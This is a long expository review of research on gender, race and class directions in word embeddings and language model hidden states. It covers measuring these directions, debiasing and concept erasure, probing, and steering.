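Controlling for frequency worked for van Loon's team, but they knew to do it only because they suspected the problem. The control could also remove evidence of prejudice, because how often people mention a group may itself reflect prejudice. The team that ran the shuffled Wikipedia experiment considers the difference in frequency between *he* and *she* a form of bias, which a researcher can measure by counting the words.

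Some findings don't seem to come from word frequency. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* reports that abstract words, such as *justify*, tend to lean more masculine than concrete words. For single words, the average correlation between masculinity and concreteness across 12 language models was small, at −0.085, and controlling for word frequency left it almost unchanged at −0.091. The correlation for phrases was stronger, at −0.252, but about half of it disappeared after controlling for the frequency, length and grammatical type of their words.

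Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing seed words of similar frequency, or by duplicating documents until the two sides appear equally often. Valentini and colleagues suggest both, but point out that balancing long lists is difficult. A third option is to skip the embedding and use the co-occurrence counts:

bias(x) = log [ P(x near female words) / P(x near male words) ]

Each probability is *x*'s share of the words near that group, so the group's overall frequency cancels out. In shuffled text this measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it had a slight masculine lean throughout. It is noisy for rare words, and it misses indirect associations, which are a main reason for using embeddings. Valentini and colleagues didn't test it on van Loon's tweets, so it is unclear whether it would have given better estimates of prejudice.

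### Tracing a reading to its documents

Researchers can also find out which documents produced a reading and then examine them. Removing one document and retraining the embedding would show how the WEAT score changes, but repeating this for every document would take far too long. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) estimate the change for GloVe without retraining. They subtract a document's word counts from the co-occurrence table, estimate how each WEAT word's vector would move if everything else in the model stayed fixed, and recalculate the score from the moved vectors.

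The team tested the estimates by removing sets of documents and retraining. The estimated and real changes matched closely, with an r-squared of at least 0.985 in every test. They then applied the method to 20 years of *New York Times* articles, in which WEAT linked men with science and women with the arts, with an effect size of 1.14. Removing 0.07% of the articles, selected with the method, reversed the association. The team also used GloVe to select the 10,000 most influential articles, less than 1% of the total. Removing these articles cut the effect size in word2vec as well, from 1.35 to 0.11.

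Most of the influential articles made sense. Those that strengthened the association included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. One that weakened it discussed the obstacles facing women in astronomy. The reading therefore reflected what the newspaper had published about men and women in science. Some influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only related ones, so a keyword search would have missed them.

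But many of the articles were influential because they contained rare test words, such as *astronomy* and *hers*. A few documents can easily move a rare word's vector, and WEAT gives that word as much weight as any other on its list. Removing random articles almost never changed the score significantly, so the reading was stable under ordinary sampling variation. The risk is greater when a corpus has a cluster of unusual documents, or when someone deliberately adds some.

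Tracing is probably less useful for detecting the frequency problem, because a name's rarity depends on the whole corpus and any particular set of tweets may not stand out. Retraining on shuffled text is a better check, since any association that remains can't come from what people wrote about the group.

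## Does one direction hold everything learned about a social category?

A gender direction can rank occupations much as people do without containing everything the embedding has learned about gender. Researchers can test how much the direction contains by deleting it and checking whether a program can still identify which words are associated with women. They have done this many times since 2016, usually to remove bias from embeddings.

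### Subtracting the gender direction

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* describes the best-known early attempt at what is often called debiasing. Tolga Bolukbasi's team took the differences between the word vectors in ten pairs, such as *she* and *he* or *Mary* and *John*, and used the first principal component of those differences, scaled to length 1, as the gender direction *g*.

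Next they decided which words should be neutral. They used dictionary definitions to pick 218 words that refer to one gender by meaning, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million entries. They subtracted the part along *g* from all the other words, as Zhou's team later did with grammatical gender, and scaled what was left back to length 1. If *g* is (1, 0) and *nurse* is (0.6, 0.8), the subtraction leaves (0, 0.8) and the scaling gives (0, 1). Finally, they adjusted pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* to differ only along *g*, which left *babysit* equally close to both.

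The team then used the embedding to generate pairs of words that differ in the way *she* and *he* do. Most crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 pairs to be stereotyped before the change and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed.

Bolukbasi's team also described "indirect bias", meaning associations between neutral words that come from gender. Before the change, *receptionist* and *waitress* were among the five occupations nearest the softball end of a line from *softball* to *football*. Afterward, *infielder* and *major leaguer* had moved up the list. The example was encouraging, but the team had no general measure of how much indirect bias remained.

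### What remained after the subtraction

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that most of the gender information remained after debiasing. They took the 500 words that leaned most strongly female in the original embedding and the 500 that leaned most strongly male, leaving out words that are gendered by definition, like *mother*. A clustering algorithm given no gender labels sorted the debiased vectors into two groups that matched the original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier to predict the original leanings of 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested it on 4,000 others, where its accuracy was 88.9%, down from 98.3% before debiasing.

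A second method did no better. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained GloVe to put gender information in the last number of each vector, which users could drop. Without that number, the clusters still matched gender with 85.6% accuracy, and the classifier reached 96.5%.

The reason is that subtracting one direction hardly changes which words are close to each other. *Nurse* no longer leans toward *she*, but it is still near *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. Bolukbasi's team found that occupations had a cosine with the gender direction of 0.08 in average size. If two words both have a cosine of 0.08, the gender direction contributes only 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to their similarity. Even at 0.3 each, it contributes only 0.09.

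Some of what remained arguably should not count as gender bias. The words that had leaned most male included *rookie* and *training camp*, and the most female included *bra* and *breastfeeding*. A classifier could do well by separating sport from clothing and childcare. These topics are associated with gender in the news, but an embedding that no longer grouped sports words together would be useless. Gonen and Goldberg's practical worry still holds, because a program that screens résumés could use such topics to favour men without seeing a word like *he*.

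Kresin (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, repeated the analysis on several embeddings and similarly found that the first component holds most of the direct bias, but that removing components distorts the space and leaves the more widely spread associations in place.

### How many directions have to go?

If removing one direction is not enough, an obvious next step is to remove more. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, to tell female-leaning words from male-leaning ones. They deleted the direction it relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left and repeated the process. After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than guessing.

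The classifiers found directions that people had missed. Deleting ten of them reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting the differences for Bolukbasi's ten word pairs reduced it only to 80.7%. The team concluded that gender occupies dozens or even hundreds of directions, many of them harder to interpret than the line from *he* to *she*.

That count depends on the method. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, averaged the vectors in each group and deleted the single direction joining the two averages. A linear classifier's accuracy fell to 50.6% after this one deletion, whereas the iterative method needed 14 rounds to get that low. The classifiers in the iterative method depend mainly on words near the boundary between the groups, so each deletion can leave much of the overall difference intact.

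A proof in *LEACE* (2023) shows why one step can be enough. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. Two groups with the same average vector therefore get the same average score whatever weights the classifier uses, and standard training can do no better than give every word the same answer. The converse also holds, so a linear classifier can learn something whenever the averages differ. For a category with two groups, removing one well-chosen direction is always enough, at least for the data used to choose it.

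The extra rounds also had effects unrelated to gender. Ravfogel and colleagues had found that their method raised the embedding's correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got 0.478 by deleting their one direction and then 34 random ones.

Two groups can have the same average and still differ. Suppose male-leaning words sit in the middle of some axis and female-leaning words sit at both ends. The averages match, but a classifier that can assign both ends to the same group will still separate male-leaning from female-leaning words. A small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds and 81.6% after the single deletion.

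### Erasing gender from language models

The hidden states of language models show the same pattern. Many of these experiments use a collection of online biographies labelled with each person's gender and occupation. *LEACE* changed the hidden states of BERT, an early language model from Google, so that linear classifiers could do no better than guess a person's gender, while accuracy at predicting occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

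Hiding gender from non-linear classifiers requires removing much more of the embedding. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) looked for the part of the space where the whole distributions for men and women match, not just the averages. A neural network originally recovered gender from BERT's hidden states with 99.4% accuracy. They kept only 150 of the 768 dimensions, which lowered that accuracy to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, but also lowered accuracy in predicting occupation from 80.0% to 65.5%.

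Gender need not fill the other 618 dimensions, because the method can only delete whole directions, along with anything else they contain. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) avoid this in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* by training two networks. The first turns each hidden state into a code that is statistically independent of gender, and the second rebuilds the hidden state from that code and the gender label. For the rebuilding to work, the code has to keep everything in the hidden state except gender.

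| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Occupation accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | about 76% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63% | about 81% |

Removing most of the information about gender can therefore leave most of the information about occupation. However, these models are small by current standards. The biographies also contain words like *she* and *his*, so much of what the classifiers recover is probably each person's stated gender, not a stereotype.

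Completely separating gender from other information may be impossible. Simai and colleagues prove that their method works perfectly if gender is independent of everything else in the text, but occupations are not independent of gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for linear methods. If an attribute is associated with the label a model needs to predict, no method can hide the attribute both overall and among items with the same label without destroying the linear signal for that label. In the paper's chest X-rays, erasure hid the presence of a chest tube across all patients, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, gender could be hidden across all the biographies but still detectable among nurses.

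Some evidence that a model has many gender directions is weaker than it looks. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) reports that five separate coordinates of a BERT model each predicted gender fairly well. A single direction usually has nonzero values on many coordinates, so one gender direction would also produce this result. Engineers tend to remove several directions anyway. For example, the repair method in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) subtracts four directions from each component it treats.

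The claim that there is a gender direction is therefore modest. It means that words or texts fall roughly in order of their gender associations along some line. For two groups, a single line can even contain all the information a linear classifier could use. But a line computed from a few word pairs misses much of that information, and no single line captures everything a neural network can recover. The finding also bears on whether researchers see only the concepts they look for, since they specified gender, but nobody had thought to specify most of the directions that Ravfogel's classifiers found.

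### Categories with more than two groups

Representing race usually takes several directions, partly because the averages for *k* groups can differ along up to *k* − 1 directions. Two averages lie on one line, but three can form a triangle, and projecting them onto a single line loses some of the differences between groups. For example, when Bolukbasi's team projected occupations onto a line from *minorities* to *whites*, *butler* and *footballer* fell near the minority end, but the projection didn't show which minority the association came from.

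*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) used linear classifiers to measure this in embeddings of face photographs. The faces belong to seven racial groups, so random guessing would be correct about 14% of the time.

| Directions removed | Accuracy for race | Accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 94.7% |
| 1 | 71.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 67.7% |
| 10 | 19.1% | 59.3% |

Gender also took several removals, although removing one well-chosen direction would have been enough to stop a linear classifier from detecting gender. The table therefore partly reflects how the method picks directions. The directions for race and gender also overlap, since removing the ten chosen for race cut the accuracy for gender to 68.3%. These results are for faces, and the numbers may be different for words.

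### Intersections

People belong to several categories at once, and stereotypes of Black women are not simply those of Black people added to those of women. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues, 2024) introduces a procedure called Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction (FISE). The researchers list occupations or traits and choose words to represent each group. They then give each occupation or trait two WEAT-style scores, one for Black versus White and one for women versus men. The two scores place it in one of four quadrants, such as Black women, and the researchers count and examine what falls in each.

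The team tested FISE on 143 occupations by comparing GloVe vectors trained on web pages with official employment figures. The embedding placed 59% of the occupations with White men and 9% with Black women, compared with 48% and 5% in the official data. It placed 57% of the occupations in the correct quadrant for race and gender, 47% for gender and class, and 51% for race and class.

Charlesworth and colleagues report that these rates are no better than chance, but they appear to have assumed that chance was 50%. Given the sizes of the quadrants, random matching would get about 37%, 27% and 37% right, so the embedding did better than their test suggests. Many of the errors involved occupations near a dividing line. For example, the embedding placed *judge* and *bartender* with White men, though slightly more than half of the people in those jobs were women. When the team kept only occupations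 with a clear majority, accuracy was about 70%.

They then applied FISE to 100 personality traits, and the results depended heavily on the model.

| Group | GloVe, web pages | GloVe, Wikipedia | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59% | 46% | 26% |
| White women | 30% | 21% | 61% |
| Black men | 6% | 10% | 7% |
| Black women | 5% | 23% | 6% |

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks that English treats White men as the default person, because in BERT most traits fall in the White women quadrant. The quadrant counts also depend on where zero falls on each scale, which varies with the seed words. The 59% therefore describes one embedding and one set of words, not English in general.

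FISE also cannot find a trait that is specific to an intersection, at least when it uses word embeddings. A trait's association with a person could be written as:

association = a × race + b × gender + c × (race × gender)

The two scores estimate *a* and *b*, but the stereotypes that interest scholars of intersectionality are often in *c*. A trait that writers apply to Black women, but not to Black men or White women, might lean only slightly toward each category and end up near the centre of the plot. Language models can in principle capture such a trait, because they compute the hidden states for *Black woman* from both words together. Charlesworth and colleagues cite work by Guo and Caliskan, who compared sentences containing names common among Black women with sentences about traits, and found traits that the models associated with Black women but not with Black people or women in general.

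## Are the same directions found inside large language models?

Large language models contain directions much like those in word embeddings, and words fall along them in roughly the order people would put them in. The evidence is strong for broad contrasts such as good and bad, but more limited for class, race and other social categories.

A word's hidden state changes with the layer and the context, so a researcher who wants to compare *opera* with *boxing* first has to choose a layer and a text to put the words in.

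### Getting one vector for a word

One option is to average over ordinary sentences. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, took 50 sentences from web pages for each of 5,000 nouns and averaged the noun's hidden states at each layer. They also tried a single prompt asking what the word means. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used four short prompts, including "Tell me about opera" and "Define the word opera". For each prompt they averaged all the hidden states at one layer, and then they averaged the four results:

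v(*opera*) = (m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄) / 4

Here m₁ is the average hidden state for the first prompt, m₂ for the second, and so on. These averages include the hidden states for "Tell me about", which are the same whichever word follows because the model processes text from left to right. They therefore mostly cancel when the researcher subtracts one word's vector from another's. Using only the last hidden state of each prompt gave similar results.

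The pair method then works as it does for word embeddings. For each direction, Kozlowski and Boutyline used ten pairs of opposites, such as *good* and *bad* or *great* and *terrible*.

Hidden states tend to point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity. Schiekiera and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the vocabulary's average vector from each word's vector. The problem is less serious for a direction such as *good* minus *bad*, because the subtraction removes whatever all the vectors share. That shared part also adds the same amount to every word's dot product with the direction, so it moves the zero point without changing the order of the words.

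### An early attempt with BERT

In *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) built directions from BERT's hidden states. Opposites made this difficult because they often fit the same sentence. "The soup was hot" and "the soup was cold" are both ordinary English, so the words around *hot* give little indication of which end of the scale it belongs to.

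They solved this by choosing which sentences to use. They took up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing each adjective, hid the adjective and had BERT predict the missing word. They discarded sentences where opposites were more likely than synonyms, and kept the 100 where synonyms were most likely. They then built each direction with the pooled method.

To test a direction, they left out one adjective at a time, rebuilt the direction from the rest and checked whether the missing adjective fell on the correct side. GloVe vectors passed for 503 of 723 directions, while BERT vectors taken from randomly chosen sentences passed for 393. Selecting the sentences deliberately and rescaling each vector dimension to a common average and spread raised BERT's total to 512. Hidden states were therefore not automatically better than word embeddings. One contrast that BERT separated poorly was *lower-class*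 and *upper-class*.

The main advantage of hidden states is that a researcher can score a single use of a word. Lucy and colleagues studied posts from 2005 to 2019 in the "manosphere", online communities where mostly male users discuss relationships and gender, often with hostility toward women. They replaced each word for women with *person* or *people*, so only the context could affect the score. On a direction from *lovable* to *detestable*, these contexts scored closer to *detestable* than those in mainstream relationship forums, especially from late 2017 to mid-2019.

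Lucy and colleagues call such measurements a "foggy window". A context may score as unpleasant because the writer dislikes women or because something unpleasant happened to a woman. Similarly, health occupations scored as *unhealthy*, presumably because doctors spend their time with sick people.

### Fixed vectors at the input

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) tested input embeddings first because these fixed vectors, which a language model starts from, are the part of the model most like word2vec.

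The comparison used a new survey by Boutyline and Ethan Johnston, which repeated the 1958 study of 360 words with a roughly representative sample of 1,750 Americans instead of 30 students. The survey kept the original 20 scales and added others for social attributes, such as *equal* to *unequal*. On average, 24 people rated each word on each scale.

The team used 28 of the scales and the 301 words that the models store as single units. In Google's Gemma 3 models, correlations between projections and average ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models showed the same pattern somewhat more weakly.

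The team then compared the angles between directions with the survey results. Words that people rate as soft also tend to get high ratings for kindness, so the soft–hard and kind–cruel directions should have a positive cosine. Across all pairs of scales in the Gemma model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the cosine between two directions had a correlation of 0.76 with the relationship between the same two scales in the survey. Many of the cosines were between 0.1 and 0.3. These are larger than chance would usually produce, since two random directions in a space of more than a thousand dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero.

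Some engineers see this overlap as a nuisance, because changing one property of a word also changes others. One remedy is "whitening", which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. When Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline whitened the embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They conclude that the overlap contains information about meaning. This is plausible, but whitening also magnifies dimensions along which words hardly vary, so some of the loss could come from amplified noise.

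### Middle layers

Researchers usually monitor and steer models at their middle layers, so Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated the analysis there. They chose layer 8 of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and layer 40 of one with 70 billion, because preliminary tests had shown clear structure at those layers.

| | Input embeddings (2025) | Middle layers (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 3: 1B, 12B, 27B | Llama 3: 3B, 70B |
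| Words and scales | 301 words, 28 scales | 360 words, 32 scales |
| Correlations with human ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 | above 0.3 to above 0.8 |
| Variance of the words' scores in three components | 40% to 55% | over 70% |
| Variance of the directions themselves in three components | – | over 45% (3B), over 33% (70B) |

The correlations were slightly higher in the small model than in the large one, and two Qwen models gave similar results. The studies used different models, words and scales, so we can't tell from the table exactly how much the correlations improve deeper in a model. But Llama's input embeddings matched the survey less well than Gemma's, so the improvement is probably real.

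The angles between directions again predicted which scales go together in the survey. They also predicted side effects when the researchers steered the models.

The second-to-last row of the table uses the words' scores, so it depends partly on which words the survey included, while the last row uses only the directions. If all 32 directions were at right angles, three components would hold 3/32, or 9.4%, of their variance. The actual figures are several times higher, so the directions overlap a great deal.

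### Osgood's three factors

Three components were of interest because of a famous result from Osgood's rating scales, a method known as the semantic differential. Osgood's *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), written with George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum, describes a study in which 100 students rated 20 concepts on 50 scales. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying judgments that could explain why scales go together, found three that made sense:

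| Factor | Typical scales | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | good–bad, kind–cruel, beautiful–ugly | 33.8% |
| Potency | large–small, strong–weak | 7.6% |
| Activity | fast–slow, active–passive | 6.2% |

Three factors therefore accounted for almost half of the variation in 50 scales. Later studies found similar factors in many countries.

The models reproduce the first factor clearly. In the Gemma embeddings, good–bad contributed most to the first component at every model size. The second component ran from words like *plain* and *base* to *spicy*, *fiery* and *charming*. The researchers call it "vibrancy", and it did not correspond to potency. The third was roughly activity, with *rapid* and *danger* at one end and *calm* and *slow* at the other.

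In the middle layers too, only the first component closely matched its counterpart in the survey. Kozlowski and Boutyline then compared the three components as a set, using a method that finds the combinations of components on each side that agree best. Agreement was high for all three combinations, but this method will find some agreement by chance, especially with only 32 scales. The evidence that models share Osgood's structure is therefore much stronger for evaluation than for potency or activity.

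Work on emotions supports part of the match without using opposites. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a map of emotions from a model's internal representations, then rotates and resizes it to fit people's ratings of how pleasant and how arousing each emotion is. For 17 emotions, the fit was statistically significant in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B, including its last 14. Pleasantness is close to evaluation, and arousal is close to activity. The researchers chose to study emotions but did not build a direction for either property.

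### Few dimensions or similar scales?

Osgood himself asked whether meaning could be so simple. He had picked his 50 scales from common adjectives, most of which were ways of calling something good or bad, and this may be partly why evaluation dominated.

To check, his team went through *Roget's Thesaurus* and took one pair of opposites from each suitable category, which gave 289 pairs. Eighteen students of advertising copywriting sorted the pairs into piles by meaning. When several pairs repeatedly landed in the same pile, the team generally kept only one. After dropping some unfamiliar words, they had 76 scales that differed as much as possible. Another 100 students then rated 20 concepts on these scales.

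Evaluation, potency and activity appeared again but explained much less of the variation. Even eight factors explained much less than three had before. Osgood compared the scales to pins in a pincushion. If many pins stand in a clump, one line through the clump passes close to all of them. Once most of the clump is gone, the same line passes close to far fewer pins. He concluded that meanings must vary along many dimensions.

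For example, the factors explained almost none of the variation in the scale from *tangible* to *intangible*. But the team had discarded eight similar pairs, including *visible* and *invisible*, and Osgood suspected that keeping them might have produced another factor. The factors a study finds therefore depend on which groups of similar scales it includes.

The 45% figure for language models also depends on the particular list of scales. The survey's scales include good–bad, kind–cruel, beautiful–ugly, sick–healthy and foolish–wise. Each has a desirable end, so the directions were almost certain to overlap. Kozlowski and his colleagues removed scales that nearly duplicated others, but they thinned the list less thoroughly than Osgood had. The figure does not mean that a model's knowledge of society fits into three dimensions, and 32 directions can cover at most 32 of the 3B model's 3,072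 dimensions.

As with the 1958 ratings, evaluation could account for some of the agreement between the models' angles and the survey's correlations. A stricter test would remove the good–bad part from every direction and scale, then check whether the angles and correlations still agree.

### Social categories

Few of the survey's scales concern the distinctions that interest sociologists most. The 2025 study dropped the *liberal* to *conservative* scale because the ratings varied too much, and the *deserving* to *undeserving* scale because there were too few pairs of opposites to build a direction. Both decisions were reasonable, since an average rating means little if people disagree about where a word belongs. But as a result, the study tested the method mainly on scales where Americans broadly agree.

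Gender is again easy to detect. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) finds that male and female words separate cleanly in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Differences between matched male and female words project strongly onto the gender direction, whereas the projections of differences between random words average close to zero.

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) covers more categories: age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. The researchers made two versions of each text, one ending with the correct answer to a question and one ending with the stereotyped answer. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states, to tell the two versions apart. In one example, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book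 a cab by phone, and the text states that the grandson was struggling. The question is who was uncomfortable with the phone. The correct answer is the grandson, and the stereotyped answer is the grandfather.

The probes worked best in the middle layers. On a measure of accuracy where guessing scores about 0.5, they averaged 0.845 in a Llama model and nearly 0.9 in Qwen and Gemma models. Socioeconomic status consistently scored highest and sexual orientation lowest.

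This seems to conflict with the weak separation of *lower-class* and *upper-class* in BERT. The models are newer and larger, and the methods also differ. A probe can use whatever pattern best separates its examples. A direction built from opposites depends on a few words and can miss information that the vectors contain, as happened with the cost of clothes in word embeddings.

However, a probe could score well on these texts by recognising wrong answers rather than stereotypes, because the story always contradicts the stereotyped answer. Comparing stereotyped wrong answers with ordinary wrong answers would help to show which the probes detect.

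Models may also exaggerate differences between groups without changing their correlation with human ratings. For example, the correlation would stay the same if a model doubled the distance between every pair of words on a scale. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compares people's free associations with those of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model in five social domains. The models' answers were less varied and formed tighter clusters, with larger gaps between groups. They also fell in regions of a word-embedding space different from those of the human answers.

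That study examined what models write, which may differ from what their hidden states contain. Schiekiera and colleagues tested eight models and found that free association was a relatively poor guide to which words are close together in the hidden states. Having the model pick, from a list of 16 words, the two most related to a cue was a much better guide. Some of the exaggeration could therefore arise when a model chooses its words. A more direct test would compare the spread of projections with the spread of human ratings.

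### Other languages

Multilingual models seem to represent much of a sentence's meaning in a form shared across languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that, in the middle layers, the hidden states for a sentence are more similar to those for its translation than to those for an unrelated sentence in the other language. A direction built from English words might therefore also work for Spanish words, though this similarity alone does not establish that.

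Tumurchuluun and colleagues ran their probes in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, and the scores varied less between languages than between social categories. In OLMo-7B, a model trained mainly on English, the probes scored 0.757 in English but averaged 0.556 in the other three languages, barely better than guessing. A model apparently needs substantial training in a language before probes can easily read this information in that language.

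Similar scores are possible even if the model uses a different direction in each language. Training a probe on English and testing it on Turkish would be a better check. Tumurchuluun and colleagues found signs of a difference when they used sparse autoencoders to pick out individual features and switched them off one at a time. Only 6% to 18% of the features they tested had effects that carried over between languages, and none had effects that carried over between all the social categories.

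Grammar makes such comparisons harder, as it did for word embeddings. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, had 12 language models write stories and news items about people in various occupations. They used a separate model to encode the texts as vectors, then trained a classifier to tell from the vectors whether the main character was male or female. The classifier was almost always right on the full texts. The researchers then deleted the characters' names and explicit gender words and tested it again. The table shows how far its score fell, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

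| Language | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| English | 0.230 to 0.365 |
| Chinese | 0.320 to 0.342 |
| French | 0.003 to 0.037 |

Grammatical gender leaves plenty of clues in a French text, even without names and words like "woman". This is a simpler explanation than French stories portraying men and women more differently.

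## Do language models use the social directions that can be read from them?

Language models use at least some of these social directions. When researchers change a model's hidden states along a direction for political slant, social class or nationality, its output usually changes. But a classifier can also read attributes from the hidden states even when those attributes have no measurable effect on the output.

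An attribute is decodable if someone can predict it from the hidden states. The model uses the attribute if changing that information would change its output. Testing whether the model uses an attribute takes an experiment on the running model.

A probe is a classifier, so it can pick up any pattern that separates the labelled groups, whether or not the model uses that pattern. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can contain linguistic properties that the model's main task doesn't require. Similarly, a model summarising a letter might encode the writer's gender, because men and women tend to choose different words, without using that information in the summary.

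### Control tasks

A high score can also come from the probe itself, because a flexible probe with enough examples can memorise which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They started from a task with 45 labels for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so *dog* might always count as a preposition. The labels follow no rule of language, so a probe can only learn them by memorising words. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

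selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They ran the test on ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scores almost as well on random labels as on real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

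A probe for social class could similarly memorise that people who mention yachts are rich. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. That reading is reasonable, but it only concerns what the hidden states contain, and a model could encode class clearly without using it.

### Names and wording

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, describe a case where what can be decoded from a model seems to differ from what the model uses. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style had more of the features that linguists associate with women, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and *we* instead of *I*. The other was more direct. Models tended to answer the first style with simpler, less formal text.

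The researchers then told the model to sign off with a common male or female name. The gender of the name had no significant effect on the complexity of the reply, while the wording of the request affected it as much as before. Yet probes on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, could detect both. Their accuracy peaked at 0.717 for the gender of the name and 0.988 for the style of wording, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Accuracy for wording stayed above 0.96 in every layer.

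The contrast is less clear than it looks. The paper's results come from GPT-4 unless otherwise noted, and it names no other model for the sign-off experiment, so the missing effect and the 0.717 probably come from different models. The wording probe may also have little to do with gender, since it could score well by detecting words like *maybe*. The probes also used an average over the whole prompt, in which one name counts for very little, and this may partly explain the lower score for names.

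To test for cause and effect, Van Koevering and Field replaced the hidden states from one version of a request with those from the other, one layer at a time. Replacing them in the first eight layers changed the output most. This shows that the early layers matter, but the two versions differ in many words, so the test can't separate the effect of gender associations from that of the other wording.

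### Pushing a word toward "beautiful"

Steering tests a single direction. The researcher adds it to the model's vectors during a run and checks whether the output changes:

new vector = old vector + α × (length of old vector) × f

Here *f* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the push. In their 2025 study of input embeddings, Kozlowski and colleagues used an α of 0.35 and then scaled the vector back to its original length. In one example, they moved *winter* toward *beautiful* and asked the model whether it associated winter more with *kind* or *cruel*. The move made the answer *kind* more likely.

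The angle between two directions predicts how large this spillover should be. Moving a vector a distance *a* along one direction also moves it *a* × cos θ along the other, where θ is the angle between them. If the cosine is 0.3, a step of 0.35 toward *beautiful* is also a step of about 0.1 toward *kind*. Across all pairs of directions, the spillover grew in proportion to the cosine. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. It was smaller in the larger models, but still substantial.

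Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same pattern in the middle layers of Llama models. They changed only the hidden states at the word being rated, so steering could affect the answer only through the model's later processing of that word. The side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion-parameter one. But the effects on the steered scale were also about ten times smaller, so they conclude that the large model is harder to steer, not that its concepts are more separate. They steered one layer at a time, and a larger model may have more ways to recover a word's usual meaning from the layers they did not steer.

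These results are good evidence that the angles between directions affect the model's answers. They don't show that the model has and uses a separate direction for kindness. Moving a word toward *beautiful* probably makes it seem better in general, and the model could answer the question about kindness from that alone.

### Political slant

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three models with about 7 billion parameters to write statements in the voice of 552 American politicians. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between words. Each probe predicted the politicians' scores on DW-NOMINATE, a scale from liberal to conservative based on voting records. The best probes reached a rank correlation of about 0.85 on politicians left out of training, compared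 with about 0.15 for probes trained on shuffled scores.

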